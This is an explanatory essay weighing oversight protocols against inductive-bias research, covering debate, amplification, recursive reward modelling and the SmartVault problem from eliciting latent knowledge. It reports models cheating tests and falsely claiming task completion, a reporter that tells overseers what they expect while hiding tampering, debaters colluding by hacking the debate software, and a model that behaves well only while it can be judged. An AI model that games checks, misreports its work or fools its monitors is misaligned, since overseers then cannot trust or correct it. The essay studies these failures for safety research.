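# Oversight protocols or inductive-bias research: where effort should go if oversight rests on generalization

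## The choice and the premise behind it

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging AI outputs that a human alone could not judge reliably or cheaply enough, and the term also covers the methods for doing so. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of training a model well with limited human oversight. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues had a harder case in mind, systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions. More human attention would ease a shortage of oversight, but it does little when the humans lack the skill to judge the outputs.

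Researchers who want to oversee models on cases that people can't judge well have two main options. They can design procedures that help people judge better, or they can study how a model that learned from the cases people can judge will behave on the rest. Work on one takes time from the other, and people in the field disagree about which deserves it.

### Why human labels stop being reliable

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers and marks the better one, a separate model learns to predict such marks, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the separate model scores highly. RLHF needs raters who can tell which answer is better.

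In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) reduced the difficulty of oversight to answering yes-or-no questions for which trainers have no answer key, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. In July 2024 he thought that hired raters could usually still tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one, but he did not expect this to last. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he pointed out that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but does not enable people to reliably evaluate harder tasks. Hiring better experts delays the problem, but eventually there are no better experts to hire.

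The problem is worst where people err in a consistent direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, singles out tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People can easily judge whether a picture contains a bus, even though the criteria are hard to define, but whether an experiment really shows that a model is honest is hard both to define and to judge. Raters' random errors tend to average out over many labels, whereas a model can learn their consistent errors. Training a model on raters' approval also removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

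Many errors by today's models are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. They worry about the same behaviour on work that no reviewer can check.

### What an oversight protocol adds

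An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure, such as debate or task decomposition, that uses AI help to produce a judgment or a training signal. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. In task decomposition, people and models split a question into parts small enough for a person to check. A simpler protocol trains one model to point out flaws in another's work. Leike describes the hope behind all of these: that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it once someone points to the line.

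Oversight protocols still leave the human judge with work to do, but they change what that work is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for making AI agents reliable, describes the protocols as ways of shifting the burden of evaluation. In a debate, the judge weighs competing explanations without doing the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators take over parts of the judgment.

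The protocol produces a verdict, which developers can use as they would have used a rater's mark. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate this way, as a source of reward labels for training. A better protocol improves the label, but it does not by itself determine what the model learns from that label. There is also little experience to draw on, as *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

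### The SmartVault

The standard illustration of this further issue comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its supervisors cannot check.

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and moving parts. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the rest, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

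Footage of a diamond on its pedestal rates very well, but so does footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, or footage of a convincing fake. Some of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the picture, and the search does not favor a safe diamond over a good picture of one. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues were unwilling to depend on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those as well.

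A more attractive remedy might be for the owner to ask the predictor about tampering. If it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, then in some sense it already contains the information that the tampering will occur. The developers add a reporter, a part of the model trained to answer questions about the information in the predictor's internal representation of the situation. They train it only on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are so clumsy that anyone can spot them.

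Two quite different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator puts the model's own knowledge into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what occupies each point in space, for example, and the direct translator would look through those points for the diamond and report where it is. The human simulator ignores all that. It takes the footage and the actions, works out what a human would believe on seeing the same evidence, and says so. Suppose the owner asks both whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

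| Case | What the camera shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the robbery fails | The diamond | On the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief leaves an obvious fake | An obvious fake | Gone | No | No |
| Later: a plan nobody can follow leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | Gone | No | Yes |

The two reporters give identical answers in training, so they have the same loss (the number that training tries to reduce), and the data cannot separate them. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it copies those mistakes.

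The inductive bias of a training process is whatever makes it settle on one policy rather than another that fits the training data equally well. A policy is a complete rule for what to do or answer in each situation. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, asks which policies a language model tends to learn by default when several achieve similar loss.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks have an inductive bias toward simplicity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments in which networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. This bias helps the SmartVault's owner if translating is simpler than simulating a person, but hurts if the predictor already contains a good model of people, which the reporter could reuse with little added complexity. The paper similarly argues that training tends to favor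 sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, because it is a simple rule that pleases many raters.

In the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a commenter objected that "inductive bias" usually refers to far lower-level properties than scheming, and the agenda's author agreed. Evidence that networks tend to learn smooth curves rather than jagged ones does not by itself show that they tend to learn honesty.

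### The premise

Overseers can reliably reward or punish a model's answers only on questions they can settle with whatever help they have. Many policies score equally well on those questions but differ on the rest, so anyone who relies on the model's other answers relies on a belief about which of these policies training produced. This is the generalization assumption, the unproved belief that good behaviour on supervised cases carries over to cases nobody can check. The premise is that every method for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors needs such an assumption somewhere.

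Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setup, an evaluator rewards an answer whenever it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The evaluator could be a person or a more elaborate mechanism, so they use the term "evaluation simulator" where Christiano and colleagues use "human simulator". They consider "robustly capable" agents, which find the best policy for their objective however the environment changes. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

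Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's opinion. Nobody finds out which until the agent meets a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem establishes a possibility but not its probability. It would not apply if the evaluator were right everywhere, or if the training method favoured honest agents. Protocol designers try to widen the range of cases in which the evaluator is right, while inductive-bias researchers look for a bias towards honesty or try to create one. Since no protocol guarantees an evaluator who is right everywhere, and nobody has yet demonstrated a dependable bias towards honesty, it seems fair to accept the premise and ask what follows.

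### Three gaps

The premise covers three gaps, and progress on one can leave the others as wide as before.

There is a gap between the questions a judge can settle and those it cannot. In the vault example, this is the step from clumsy tampering to undetectable tampering. Bowkis and colleagues give a more practical case, in which developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The developers cannot measure whether this worked, because they cannot score the experiment's design. Oversight protocols address the gap directly by enabling the judge to settle more questions.

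The gap between training and deployment is different because it can arise even on questions a judge could settle. A reporter may be accurate about the thieves it saw in training and unreliable about a new kind of thief, even though any guard could check its answers. Bowkis and colleagues treat this gap separately and worry about it less, arguing that developers can keep training a model on data from its actual use.

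Lastly, a judge's verdict can differ from the truth. A rater who watches a perfect fake and marks the diamond safe has given a wrong verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. A key assumption is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach a human. To cover the gap between training and deployment, the argument needs a separate claim that continued training will keep the error rate below a fixed limit. A developer who knows that the verdicts are flawed may still hope that the model will learn the truth behind them. This is the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels with the aim that the model will outperform the supervisor.

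Even if every verdict in training were correct, the verdicts would not establish how the model answers questions that the judge cannot settle, as the engineer's example shows.

### Depending on generalization and working on it

Even if every oversight method depends on generalization, it does not follow that researchers should study generalization. That depends on where the next researcher, or the next million dollars, would do the most good, which is a separate question from what oversight methods need in order to work.

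The same choice arises in medicine, where every clinical trial rests on the assumption that future patients will resemble those in the trial. A hospital with money to spare might still do better to run a larger trial than to study this assumption, if the assumption is usually sound or nobody has a promising way to study it.

So the priority depends partly on how often the assumption holds without any help. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy questions carried over to hard ones surprisingly well. The experiments used open models of up to 70 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, with questions ranging from third-grade science to college level. If this were true of every hard question, oversight would depend completely on generalization, but there would be little need to research it. However, the hard questions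 had known answers, which let the experimenters score them. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports less encouraging results from stress tests of easy-to-hard training and of methods that use no labels. The tests covered three deliberately difficult conditions, and no technique did reliably well on all three.

A poor result does not settle which to prioritize either. It makes the problem look more important, but it may also mean that the problem is intractable, in which case the money is better spent on reducing the number of questions that depend on generalization. Choosing between them requires knowing how many more questions a judge could assess with a better protocol, and whether researchers can learn to predict and change inductive bias.

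We also cannot rank the two programmes by dependence, because each depends on the other. Bowkis and colleagues note that developers who train on an easier stand-in task could use an oversight protocol to check whether the skill carried over to the hard task. With a good enough theory of generalization, they could instead predict this without evaluating the hard task.

The dispute is over priority, and there are three main positions. Buhl and colleagues support work on protocols because they think incremental progress on debate and related techniques is possible and valuable, even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research. Christiano and colleagues put their effort into making training select the direct translator, because they believe the ELK problem would remain even if debate and similar protocols worked as well as anyone hopes. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *Scalable oversight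 and weak to strong generalization*, argues that researchers should treat stronger overseers and better generalization as a single research direction, combine the techniques freely, and test each against the other.

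## The case for designing better oversight protocols

People who favour work on protocols can accept that oversight rests on generalization, because the number of questions left to generalization depends on the protocol. A good protocol may let a person settle questions far harder than that person could answer alone. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, three designs from 2018, show how this could work, and each gives the human a different job.

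### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument until it reaches a claim a person can settle, rather than comparing the two places in full. The system that runs out of replies loses.

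Developers infer much more from this than the judge decided. If Bob is a strong debater who wants to win, he presumably attacked the weakest point in Alice's case, so the failure of his attack is also evidence for the points he didn't attack. Irving and colleagues base the approach on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

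Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. At the bottom are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 simple facts. At five minutes each, a person would need about 833 hours to check them. In a debate, Alice states her claim and its ten supports, and Bob picks the support he says is false. Alice gives ten supports for that one, and Bob picks again. After four picks they have reached a single fact, and the judge spends five minutes on it. (Bob could instead object that some set of ten supports doesn't establish the claim above it, in which case the judge checks that step.)

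If one of 10,000 facts is false, a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Debate does better only because Bob knows which fact is false or can work it out. If he can't, the verdict is little more reliable than the random check. This can happen with what Barnes and Christiano (2020) called obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes these as chains of argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no concise rebuttal.

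### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues backed their proposal with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems need. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They then asked which problems H could settle as the AI systems were allowed more moves. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is some x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

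| What H does | Form of the problem | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question itself | H(q) | P |
| Checks an answer that one system proposes | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Checks an answer after a rival has replied | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go that limits the number of turns. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer in polynomially many steps.

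One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion, and how many of them fall in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who has so far only added and subtracted, tests whether it is prime. Because Bob can expose a false total this way, Alice's best strategy is to give the true one at the start.

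The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies H without error. Real training would have to find something close to optimal play, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only". They worry that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a debate along one line of argument may work badly for questions whose answers depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together. For the second problem, they propose that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure that this works in general.

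They acknowledge that the judge's job could become strange. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one logical step between concepts the judge has never met. A person can sometimes check that such a step is valid without understanding the terms. We can't use complexity theory to determine whether people can do this reliably while a skilled debater tries to slip a flaw past them, because that depends on human judgment.

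In the original debate scheme, the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. This makes the honest side's task more realistic, but it doesn't reduce bias in the judge.

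### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, the human manages the work more than judges it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert breaks a question into smaller ones, sends these to copies of the model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to produce that answer by itself.

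At first the copies' replies are useless, so the expert can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The expert can then delegate easy questions to the copies and answer slightly harder ones. The model learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the expert has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. The expert might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The expert decides which questions are worth asking and how to weigh the answers, for instance how much more it is worth spending now to lower costs later. The construction estimate comes from a copy of the model, which learned to make such estimates in earlier rounds, and the expert does not check it.

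The developers therefore infer that the combined answer is good enough to train on because its parts are sound and a sensible person put them together. In the tree of 10,000 facts, nobody would have to follow the whole argument. Each round covers one split into ten parts and one recombination, and relies on earlier rounds for everything lower in the tree.

The method doesn't require efficient teamwork, because the model has something to learn from as long as ten copies and an expert do even slightly better than one copy. Small errors are a bigger concern. If an answer needs all ten of its parts to be right, and each part is independently right 99% of the time, the answer is right only about 90% of the time. If ten such answers are combined in the same way, the result is right only about 37% of the time, unless the expert notices that some of the parts conflict.

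The original experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. These results are encouraging for the training loop, but the program was already written to divide each problem, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can do the same for real tasks.

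### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that humans judge finished work, as in RLHF, but with help from AI agents. Developers train a first agent on tasks that people can judge unaided. That agent helps people evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. At each stage, a reward model trained on these assisted judgments supplies the reward for training the next agent.

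One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person who had to read every draft would give feedback very slowly. Instead, assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person rates the novel using these reports. Each assistant has an easier job than the novelist, one that most educated people could do themselves, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way.

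The person uses the reports to rate the novel. To use that rating as a reward, developers must also believe that the reports are accurate and together cover everything that matters. Coverage is harder to ensure. If no assistant looks at some aspect of the novel, the novelist can do anything with that aspect without being penalized. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a list of things to check and another to point out what the list omits.

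In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes the scheme as a series of levels. Finding bugs is a level-one task if a person can confirm each reported bug. Writing a whole code base is a level-two task, because a person can judge it only with the bug-finder's help. If proving that a bug exists requires a complicated test that a person needs an assistant to check, the code base moves up to level three.

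The levels work only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for a bare yes-or-no question, since checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. They would have the agent explain its answer, because a person can evaluate an explanation more easily. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

### Cheaper judgments

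Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks these protocols are valuable mainly for improving the trade-off between the quality of oversight and the human time it takes. He considers a company whose AI systems take a great many actions. Its staff could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on all of them. Most explanations of these protocols instead feature an AI system whose work no human could ever understand, which he thinks is a less central part of their value.

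Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 code changes a week and a team has 40 hours a week to review them. If a proper review takes 4 hours, the team can review 10 changes, or 1%. If an assistant cuts each review to 10 minutes by identifying the suspicious lines and explaining how to test them, the team can review 240 changes, or 24%.

The quick review covers 24 times as many changes, so the team will find more bugs overall as long as it catches more than about 4% of the bugs that a full review would. But this calculation treats all bugs alike. If the assistant consistently overlooks one kind of bug, the extra coverage will only teach the system more firmly that such bugs are acceptable.

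Shlegeris expects cost to be the binding limit on oversight because he thinks much of the risk from AI comes from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. If such a system did something dangerous, the developers could probably recognize it by spending the project's entire budget on examining that one action. They will never do that for a routine action, so what they miss will depend on how many hours they can spend on each one, which a better protocol can change.

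Some theoretical results suggest that better protocols could greatly reduce the judge's work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out the result of every step in a long calculation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result at that step and the step's two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 bits for the pointer and 3 for the check. More generally, they prove that any problem debate can decide efficiently can be decided with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

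These savings are in bits, and the judge is again an algorithm that makes no mistakes. A human might need all afternoon to decide a single bit, such as whether a line of code is malicious. So the theorem makes the 10-minute review more plausible but can't show that it is achievable.

Shlegeris also suggests that if powerful models learn a lot from each training example, developers may do better with a few very careful judgments than with many quick ones. In that case the team might prefer its 10 four-hour reviews, and a protocol would be most useful for making those reviews more accurate. He wants research on how this balance changes as models grow.

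His argument also means that developers can assume less about the work they don't review. If they review 240 of 1,000 changes, they still have to trust the model on the other 760. But if they choose the 240 at random, the rest are the same sort of work, and a person could have reviewed any of them. As long as the model can't tell which changes the team will review, trusting the rest is much like trusting the untested items from a factory that tests a random sample. Trusting a model on questions that nobody could check requires a far stronger assumption.

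### Shortening the distance

Supporters of oversight protocols argue that designing better ones should take priority. Each time a protocol lets people judge harder tasks, it narrows the gap in difficulty across which they have to trust generalization.

A shorter distance clearly means less risk if models go wrong gradually as questions get harder. The SmartVault's human simulator is a less favourable case because it goes wrong as soon as the judge does. If the judge gets an assistant, the simulator can learn to predict what the two would conclude together, and it will still go wrong where their ability ends. But it will answer correctly on every question that the protocol has newly brought within the judge's reach, so supporters can claim a benefit without assuming that failures are gradual. They can't claim that the danger shrinks in proportion to the number of unsettled questions, since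 the remaining questions may well be the ones where a wrong answer does the most harm.

Some of these extensions could be valuable even if the method stops working soon after. Leike said in his talk that level two alone would get us very far. It would give developers access to any work whose flaws a person could confirm once an assistant pointed them out, which he thinks includes a good deal of AI safety research.

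The protocols rely on generalization even for questions they can handle. After training, developers can skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer. To save human time, Irving and colleagues would also train a model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it decide most debates. In amplification, the trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the step-by-step procedure that produced its training data. Developers can at least test for some of these failures of generalization. For example, they can show the same debate to a person and to the predictor and measure how often the two disagree, as Irving and colleagues point out. They can't make such a comparison for questions the protocol can't handle.

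### Krueger's circularity objection

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling, later objected in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* that arguments for these methods tend to be circular. He paraphrases the reasoning as "this system is safe because the system we used as an assistant was safe". The 2018 paper had compared the method to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Krueger objects that nobody has established the first case, because nobody yet knows how to build a safe assistant.

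He would rather researchers aim for simpler behaviour that people feel competent to judge without AI systems trained to interpret it for them. He opposes building "AI CEOs", a common example of a system that would need this kind of oversight, and thinks work on overseeing them mostly amounts to making AI more capable. He does see a use for AI-assisted judgment as a second safeguard, where developers release a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help.

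Krueger added the point about circularity in an edit, and no one in the thread answered it directly, though commenters did respond to his wider case against the research. One argued that the danger comes from models that could do a chief executive's job, whether or not anyone gives it to them. If such models exist, the commenter said, people will probably need aligned AI systems to do complex work that helps them survive, so a norm against building larger models makes more sense than a norm against aligning models on complex tasks. Krueger replied that he saw no conflict between the two norms, since a world careful enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other.

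Another commenter replied that making simple behaviour safe also looks like capabilities research, since Krueger expected it to require models that learn from fewer examples. Krueger largely agreed, but wanted a norm of doing less ambitious things properly.

A third reply strengthens the case against prioritizing protocols. The commenter argued that companies will have every incentive to find ways of training models beyond human level once this becomes feasible, so safety researchers should work on something the companies will neglect. The strength of this argument depends on whether a company that wants more capable models would build the same protocols as one that wants honest judgments. It might not, since a company can profit from answers that merely persuade its customers.

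The protocols' designers have a partial answer to the circularity. Leike's first assistant works only on tasks that people can judge unaided, so its training doesn't depend on an earlier assistant. A person can confirm any bug it reports, but can't tell when it has found a bug and left it out. Developers can estimate how often this happens by planting bugs and checking whether the assisted reviewers find them. Leike proposes a similar test. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble the ones a model would hide.

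The objection applies less to debate, because the judge doesn't have to trust either debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat both as untrustworthy and rely on competition between them. The judge must still trust that they are really competing, and that a debater who sees a flaw will point it out. Two copies of the same model might instead find a way for both to be rewarded, for example by hacking the software that runs the debate, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge.

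Leike says it becomes really hard to know when to trust an assistant at the higher levels, where people can no longer confirm its reports on their own. He worries that a model may be better than its developers at identifying a task's level. It could behave well on every task up to level three, where its overseers can still judge it, then recognize a level-four task and pursue its own goals.

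## The case for studying which reporter training selects

The case for studying inductive bias grants that the oversight protocols work, unlike Leike's level-four problem, which begins where they stop working. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling produce assistants that investigate the world as well as their budget allows and honestly describe what they find. They then construct a reporter that fits all the resulting data and still hides tampering. Christiano turned to this problem after some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, both of which he had helped to invent.

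### Honest answers and answers that score well

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had described nearly the same training that the SmartVault's reporter receives, but for a system with an ordinary job, such as making money for its owner. If the system buys shares because it expects a merger, the developers hope it will mention the merger when the owner asks what is going on.

The intended policy, as he called it, is to answer honestly, to the best of the system's ability. The instrumental policy gives good answers only because they score well in training, so its answers may get worse where nobody can tell good answers from bad ones. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator follows the intended policy, and the human simulator is one form of the instrumental policy.

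After about seven years of discussing alignment with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the optimists expected to find some strategy that would get sufficiently capable models to generalize to honesty. Their expectation is sensible, because the most natural way for a system to answer questions may be to put what it already knows into words.

Christiano worried about label errors, and also that a system could reuse its model of people to guess what a rater would say, but might have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. He suspected that the training could fail in many other ways. Some alignment researchers he knew doubted the whole project, but he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

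### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for such cases by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a world in which that method might produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter there anyway. If neither reply works, the builder has to propose another method. Christiano and colleagues like the game partly because they can go through many methods in the time it would take to test one experimentally.

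The breaker wins only if the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a concrete question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, even though the predictor contains the right answer and the system understands the question. The builder's method must use only a little more computation than training the same system without safeguards, because developers would otherwise have an economic incentive to skip it.

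In ARC's main test case, the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, such as the location of the diamond or the voltage on a wire, with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference means calculating how likely the possible values of some variables are, given observations of others. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's, while the human simulator does inference in the human's network.

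Real neural networks are much messier than this predictor. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes honesty easier to train, and they would be surprised if a method worked on realistic predictors but failed on this one.

### Three ways to get better labels

Training on easy cases does not rule out the human simulator, because the labels record what an observer believes. The builder can try to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer.

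The person operating the vault could write the labels. Suppose a trusted operator tries to fool an observer, and the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator writes the label, a reporter that gives the observer's answer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

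The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter fits the operator's labels, because the operator's plan came from the same stock of human ideas. It makes mistakes only where the predictor fails to detect the trick, and the direct translator makes the same mistakes. Later, the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the thorough observer would see nothing suspicious, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

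Under an oversight protocol, people could use AI assistants to learn about the transistors, devise attacks that use the new knowledge, and label the results correctly. However, people and their assistants learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments, while the predictor learned by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce its loss. These two ways of learning may require very different amounts of computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one to explain to a biologist why a particular protein folds as it does.

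So the breaker proposes a reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget could produce. As far as those people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly. If the vault's AI exploits something they could not have learned within the budget, the reporter's answers will leave it out.

This counterexample would fail if people with assistants could learn whatever gradient descent learns with a similar amount of computation, and Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder might one day show this. Researchers who reduce the computation that AI assistance needs therefore weaken the breaker's case, but to defeat it, people with assistants would have to match gradient descent on every kind of knowledge.

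Imitative generalization tries to spare people the work of doing science by using gradient descent to search for changes to their picture of the world. For each possible change, a trained model estimates what a person with AI assistance would predict after adopting it. The search favours changes that lead to accurate predictions and penalizes those people consider improbable. A person then uses the improved picture to operate the vault and label what happened.

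But the best picture for predicting camera footage might not contain anything that obviously corresponds to a diamond. A person could use it to predict every pixel and still not know where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Given a few years, people might work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But the builder still has to explain how people would recognize the right match. This is the same problem the game started with. People have a network that predicts well and need a rule for turning its variables into answers, and ordinary training might give them a human simulator.

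Christiano and colleagues conclude that these ways of collecting data are not enough. Some regularizer or inductive bias has to favour the direct translator.

### Penalizing the human simulator

A regularizer is a term added to the training objective that penalizes some policies for a property other than their answers. With a regularizer, training tries to minimize

total = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

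where λ sets how much the penalty counts. ARC's sample code uses 0.1. Suppose the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so each has a loss of 0, and their penalties are 40 and 60. Their totals are 4 and 6, which favours the direct translator. When the losses tie, the exact value of λ makes no difference to the ranking as long as it is above zero. The builder's task is to find a property for which the human simulator always has the larger penalty.

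A complexity penalty can favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but only if the predictor is small enough. The human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only needs a map of how each human concept appears in the predictor. That map grows with the predictor, so the breaker can make the direct translator the more complex of the two by choosing a larger predictor. Suppose human reasoning takes 1 million parameters to describe, and translation takes one parameter for every ten variables in the predictor. If the predictor has 1 million variables, the direct translator needs 100,000 parameters, and the penalty favors it. If the predictor has 100 million variables, the direct translator needs 10 million parameters, and the penalty favors the human simulator, which still needs only 1 million.

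Christiano and colleagues give a more detailed example using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. People in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or drift. A translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while a simulator has to store only the rules people use to predict the objects. If the objects are large enough, the patterns could take up more space than the rules.

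The builder could penalize computation time instead. A simulator has to do inference in the human's entire network to answer even one question, while a translator can often look up something the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, lookup could be slow too, and the simulator's inference might be quick on the training cases. Harder cases don't necessarily help, because both reporters might fail on, for instance, an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this penalty than about one on complexity, because a cleverly chosen set of training cases might give the translator a large enough speed advantage, but they left this for further research.

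Another penalty relies on the predictor computing its predicted footage last. The human simulator needs that footage, so the builder can penalize a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind whichever parts of the predictor it reads. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen will rip.

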